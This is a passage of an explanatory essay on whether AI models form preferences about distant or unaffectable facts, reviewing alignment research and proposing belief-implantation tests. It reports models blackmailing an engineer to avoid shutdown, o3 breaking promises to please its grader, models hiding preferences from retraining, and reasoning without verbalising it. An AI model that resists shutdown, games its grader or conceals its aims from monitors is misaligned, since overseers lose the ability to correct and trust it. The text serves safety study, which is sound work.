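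The conclusion applies only to reward, which is one part of training. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal computations, and training may reach one more easily than the other. But developers understand these tendencies much less well than they understand their own scoring rules.

The difference between the three models could also matter later. If one of them eventually plans space missions, or if simulators offer it planets, its actions will be able to affect the outside fact.

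*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a small-scale version of the problem, in which an AI was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin. Researchers can reveal this kind of mistake by moving the coin. They can't test a preference about a distant galaxy by changing the galaxy, but they may be able to change what a model believes about it.

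### Where the argument breaks down

Non-separable preferences can affect how much reward a model earns. Suppose a model values goods by the square root of their total number everywhere and believes that 100 exist elsewhere. If it can choose between 5 nearby goods for sure and an even chance of 0 or 11, it gambles. A model that took the square root of the number of nearby goods alone would choose the sure 5. If the grader awards one point per nearby good, the gamble earns 5.5 points on average and the sure option earns 5, so the first model earns more reward on average.

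The developers still wouldn't know which kind of model they had produced, because a model that simply wants as many nearby goods as possible gambles too. They could tell the two models apart by convincing each that there are no goods elsewhere. The square-root model would then switch to the sure 5, while the other would keep gambling.

Reward can also work against an outside preference. A model that reasons evidentially may, like Ada, prefer an act worth 8 locally to one worth 10 because it takes the act as a sign of something good elsewhere. A grader that scores only local results will give it 2 points less, so training will tend to push the model toward the act worth 10. Training might recover the 2 points by making the model care less about distant places, or by making it reason causally while leaving its preferences as they were.

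The effect of training on updateless reasoning depends on the method. Suppose a model were trained on counterfactual mugging. If the method compared whole policies by their average reward, the model would learn to pay, since paying averages $5,050 and refusing averages $100. If the method credited each act only with what followed in the same episode, the model would learn to refuse, because every payment loses $100. Neither method would require the model to care about the world where the coin landed tails.

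The argument also assumes that the model thinks it cannot influence the outside fact. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may think it can influence the operators' world, and a preference about that world could then change its behaviour even under causal decision theory.

Finally, a grader can ask the model whether it wants the colony to thrive. If the three models all value honesty, they will give three different answers. But training can shape answers like any other behavior, and a grader that rewards "yes" may only teach a model to say yes. Asking is informative if the model already reliably reports its preferences accurately, and developers would need another way to check that.

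### What fills the gap

Where reward doesn't determine these preferences, pretraining may have a lot of influence. People often write about wanting strangers they will never meet to be happy, and about how unfair it would have been if a lottery had been fixed. Anthropic thinks developers mostly don't have to instil human-like behaviour in AI assistants. If so, a model might pick up some ordinary human outside preferences along with the rest of a human-like character. Its training data will also include a lot of science fiction in which AIs want much stranger things.

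Some evidence suggests that models fall back on pretraining in unfamiliar situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one of these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, but in the tests it worked alone with software tools. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. Safety training probably includes few examples about distant galaxies, so models could also fall back on pretraining when reasoning about them.

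They then tried several ways to improve the model's behaviour:

| Additional training | Test | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | Average of three dilemmas | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning | Average of three dilemmas | 22% | About 3% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, plus stories about good AIs | Blackmail | 65% | 19% |

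(The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.)

The most efficient training material was quite unlike the tests. It showed an AI giving thoughtful advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. About 3 million tokens, or fragments of words, of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. A Claude model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

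The improvement from the documents also lasted through further training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train several versions of a small Claude model on tasks about avoiding harm, and the versions that had already trained on the constitution stayed ahead. This matters for outside preferences because reward would do little to preserve or remove one learned from a document.

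These tests show that written reasons and stories can change a model's behaviour in situations the text never mentions, so writing about concern for distant people might help to instil it. But the tests were all about harm within the model's own surroundings, and they don't show that a model would come to want anything for distant people.

In the same experiments, training on close copies of the tests improved results on those tests but not on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such copies, almost never used blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

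Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the ethical advice, since Kutasov and colleagues presented that as unusually good at generalizing. But Lindsey's observations make it risky to assume that a paragraph in a constitution about distant people would produce a stable preference about them.

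An outside preference could also arise without anyone writing about it. Suppose developers reward a model for treating its users and the people around them well. The model might learn any of these aims:

- that people are well, wherever they are
- that the people it can affect are well
- that the grader gives it a high score

All of them can produce the same behaviour while the grader is accurate, but only the first includes an outside preference. The first is slightly simpler than the second, which adds a restriction, so training that favours simple aims might favour it. The third is also simple, though, and reinforcement learning gives a model plenty of practice at it.

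### A worldview designed for AIs

Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes to teach AIs a belief about an outside fact and rely on their wish to survive. The proposal, called Simulation Theology, starts from a comparison with people who have psychopathic traits. Habdank argues that they often behave well only under supervision, but that belief in an all-seeing God restrains some of them. An AI could have a similar belief in computational terms:

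1. Our world is a simulation, and its purpose is to train humanity for work in base reality.
2. Its operator sees everything and can intervene or end the simulation.
3. An AI that killed, enslaved or pacified humans would make the simulation useless.
4. The operator would then probably stop the AI or shut the simulation down.
5. The AI can't escape to base reality or take humanity's place, so it should protect people for its own sake.

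Of the four agents that may be in a simulation, this plan is meant for the survival agent, which need not have any preference about the operator's world. Suppose an AI values its survival at 100 and would gain 5 by harming people. If the theology is true, harming them adds 20 percentage points to its chance of being shut down. An AI that gives the theology a probability of t expects to lose 0.2 × 100 × t = 20t by harming people, so it refrains if t is above 25%, where the expected loss exceeds the gain of 5.

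The plan therefore needs the AI to keep a fairly high credence in a detailed story for which there is little evidence. Habdank admits that a superintelligent AI might reject this story for simpler ones, or find loopholes. The AI could also pretend to believe the story, and it may consider that there might be operators with other purposes, including some who would reward the harm.

Habdank presents all this as a hypothesis for testing, not as a claim about reality, and offers a plan in four phases:

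- Fine-tune existing models on scenarios that involve the theology, then measure their honesty and look for mentions of the operator in their reasoning.
- Search inside the models for representations of its main ideas, and see whether these survive hostile prompts.
- Write the theology into a model's constitution and compare the result with standard methods.
- Include it in pretraining and run the usual tests of deception and other misbehaviour.

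Success would mean less deception, a smaller gap between the values a model expresses and how it behaves, and good behaviour in new situations. Habdank hasn't run these tests. They are reasonable, but a good result would be hard to attribute to the theology, because Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour with stories about kind AIs that had nothing to do with simulations. A fair test would compare the model with a second one trained on the same material with the operator left out. Telling the first model that the operator had stopped watching would also help, since an AI that behaves well only out of fear of being shut down should then behave worse.

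### Fitting a utility function to answers

Researchers could detect a model's preferences by asking it many questions and checking whether its answers are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues did this with 23 language models and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They made each model choose between two outcomes at a time. They asked about each pair 20 times and swapped the order in half of the trials, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

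Comparing every outcome with every other would take 124,750 pairs. By default the method picks about 9,000 informative ones. It then gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Suppose "the distant colony thrives" has an average utility of 0.9 and "you receive a coffee mug" has −0.1, each with a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then 1/√1 = 1, and the model should pick the colony about 84% of the time.

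For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of the choices that Mazeika and colleagues had left out of the calculation, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Larger models had more consistent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like Carl's preferences over tea, coffee and juice. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate an outcome's utility from a large model's internal activity as it processed the description.

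One could easily add outside facts to the list, for instance that everyone in a galaxy beyond the event horizon is free of pain. A model would probably rank this above a coffee mug, and might do so consistently. But the choice is hypothetical, and the answer changes nothing in the galaxy. Ada's neighbour, who wouldn't spend a cent on the colony, might give the same answer in a survey because it sounds decent. A model has read millions of decent answers, so it could answer 500 questions consistently without having the preference, like an actor who knows a part well.

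The internal measurements make it less likely that the answers are noise, but they don't show whether the answers express the model's own preferences. A model playing a caring character also needs some internal record of what that character would prefer.

Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers about their values when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". The difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. Someone surveying a model's outside preferences would therefore have to decide whether to ask what "Claude" prefers or what "you" prefer.

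Checking answers for consistency can still help rule out stable preferences. If a model's ranking of distant outcomes reversed whenever someone reworded the question, it would be hard to believe that the model had a stable preference about them.

### Choices after reading a constitution

A researcher tried a more specific test in March 2026, using Bostrom's idea of a cosmic host. The researcher wrote several constitutions for an imaginary superintelligence and gave them to a model one at a time as part of its instructions. In each of 30 scenarios based on science fiction, fantasy and myth, the model chose between an answer that favoured human welfare, one that favoured reducing suffering and one that favoured the host's preferences. Most results came from three runs of each scenario.

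With no constitution, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's preferences 18% of the time. A constitution that gave the host a 90% chance of existing raised this rate by 17 points to 35%, while one that gave it a 10% chance lowered the rate by 15 points. The 90% constitution raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate by only 3 points.

Another text kept only policy-level reasoning, such as sticking to commitments and choosing rules that very different agents could all follow, and left out aliens, simulations and the host. It raised Gemini's choices for the host by 25 points, more than the constitution that described the host did. The researcher took this as evidence that Gemini was responding to the structure of the reasoning and not just to talk of aliens.

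A simpler interpretation is also possible. The 90% constitution also gave absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and the policy-level text didn't. In one scenario, this priority led several models to abandon the host for the sake of trillions of suffering simulated beings. Removing it might account for much of Gemini's larger shift. The researcher acknowledged this and suggested a good further test, giving Gemini a constitution of the same length and style with its reasoning scrambled.

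The researcher also gave the models questions based on Newcomb's problem. With the 90% constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory. Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12 points, although its choices for the host rose by only 4. So a model can become more willing to reason evidentially without becoming much more willing to serve distant beings, and ECL would need both.

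The sample is small. Three runs of 30 scenarios give 90 choices, so 3 percentage points is about three choices and 17 is about fifteen, and repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent evidence. Language models wrote the scenarios and most of the constitutions, so the test may partly measure how models respond to science fiction written by other models. In two group discussions, Gemini 3 Pro misread the 10% constitution and insisted that it expressed something like 90%.

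The model made these choices after reading instructions, and it may have followed them without adopting their values, as a person can when playing a role. Training on a constitution might have a deeper or weaker effect. Google and Anthropic have since replaced the models in the test. The first successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, moved by 12 points with the 90% constitution and 26 with the policy-level text, so the effect of the policy-level text persisted through at least one change of model.

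### Giving two copies opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and at OpenAI, studied whether a model tries to do what its users and developers want or what its grader rewards. This preference is also hard to see in ordinary behaviour, because the two aims lead to the same acts whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

It isn't enough to describe a grader in the prompt and watch what happens. Some models recognise the description as a test. In one case, a model said that it should side with users because graders would reward that. So Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed, in five steps:

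1. They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as true.
2. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style.
3. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of the claims.
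5. They measured how often each copy used the style.

Let R(grader f, users not-f) be the rate at which a copy uses style f when it believes that the grader wants f and users want the opposite. The measure is

gap = R(grader f, users not-f) − R(grader not-f, users f).

A positive gap means the model's behaviour follows the grader. The documents describe only what people and graders want. They leave out how AIs behave because the model might imitate that behaviour.

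In early trials, Højmark and colleagues instilled only a belief about what the grader wanted, and the model sometimes inferred that users wanted the same thing. A change in its code could then have been an attempt to please either. Teaching the model that the grader and users have opposing preferences solves this problem, because it can't please both.

They checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please a known party (users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership). On short programming tasks, each model's largest gap favoured the party it had been trained to please. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), also reports a test on a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

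The most striking results come from OpenAI's o3, at stages of its reinforcement learning that included no safety training. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without it. One copy believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, while the other believed the reverse.

| | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
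| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Someone who saw only the copy that broke 9% of its promises might have concluded that the model was honest.

This is good evidence that a change of belief can reveal a difference that behaviour normally hides. It also suggests that long reinforcement learning can make a model care more about its grader, an aim that leaves no room for concern about distant people. But the result is limited to particular tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training. The result also bears on Simulation Theology, because an AI that protects humans out of fear of an operator is also trying to please a grader. Habdank hopes to make the AI believe it cannot escape the grader,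 so its good behaviour would last only as long as that belief did.

### How the test could cover an outside fact

Højmark and colleagues expect their method to work for other dispositions that a model might hide or adjust when it recognises a test. The following adaptation to outside preferences is a suggestion, and its numbers are invented.

The false belief given to each copy has to include a way for the model to affect the distant settlers. Convincing one copy that they are thriving and the other that they are starving wouldn't help. If the model's concern for them is separable and it sees no way to affect them, both copies will write the same code. Suppose instead that one copy's documents describe a relay that reads the model's code and sends the settlers supplies whenever it finds double quotation marks, while the other copy's documents say that single quotation marks trigger the relay.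 Neither the model nor anyone else on Earth will ever hear what happens to the settlers. In both sets of documents, users mildly prefer the style that does nothing for them.

The measure is how often the copy that thinks double marks help the settlers uses them, minus how often the other copy does. A model that cares only about users might use double marks 20% of the time in the first copy and 80% in the second, a gap of −60 percentage points. A model that cares more about the settlers might use them 80% of the time in the first copy and 20% in the second, a gap of +60 points.

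This test uses the same kind of lever that showed Ada's concern for a distant galaxy, except that the model only has to believe the lever is real. The objection that a lever changes the subject has the same answer as in Ada's case.

The result could still mislead. A model might help the settlers because it infers that its developers would approve, which is the problem the contrast was meant to solve. The documents could describe developers who want users to come first, but a model that cared about the settlers might then defer to the developers anyway, and the test would mostly measure obedience. Describing the developers as only mildly preferring that users come first seems a reasonable compromise.

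A useful control would have the relay turn over pebbles on an uninhabited planet. If the gap were +60 for settlers and +50 for pebbles, the model would mostly be responding to how prominent the relay was in its training.

A second pair of documents could test for evidential reasoning by replacing the relay with a distant population of similar models, whose choices tend to match this model's and do affect the settlers. If the model responded to the relay but not to the distant models, it would probably care about the settlers and reason causally. If it responded to neither, the second test would provide no evidence about its decision theory.

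Researchers could test for non-separable preferences, in which the value of something nearby depends on what exists elsewhere, without giving the model a way to affect anything elsewhere. They could convince one copy of the model that something it values, such as living forests, is abundant elsewhere, and convince another copy that there is none. They would then offer both copies the same choice between a safe plan and a risky one for saving a nearby forest. A model that cares only about nearby forests should make the same choice in both cases. A model that mainly wants forests to survive somewhere should be more cautious when it believes the nearby forest is the last one.

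All of these tests depend on the model believing the documents and using that belief in its work. Højmark and colleagues changed an earlier recipe so that models would recall the implanted claims more readily, but in some programming environments the models still often failed to do so. The claim that a relay sends supplies across the universe is much harder to believe than the claim that a grader prefers double quotation marks. A gap near zero could therefore simply mean that the documents hadn't worked. Future models might also learn to be suspicious of training documents, as some already are of prompts.

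A model could also hide a preference on purpose. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may please its grader to protect some other aim from retraining. If such a model wanted to help the settlers but thought a grader was watching, it might write whatever the users preferred. Reading the model's written reasoning would be a weak safeguard. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

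Researchers can look for unspoken reasons in a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues cite two examples from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell. These changes are better evidence of a motive than the representation alone, since a model can represent something that doesn't motivate it.

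Someone could look for a representation of the settlers in the same way, suppress it, and see whether the model still chose the marks that sent them supplies. A sensible first subject would be a model trained to care about the settlers, as Højmark and colleagues did with their three parties. If the method failed to detect the concern there, finding nothing in an ordinary model would be little evidence that the concern was absent.
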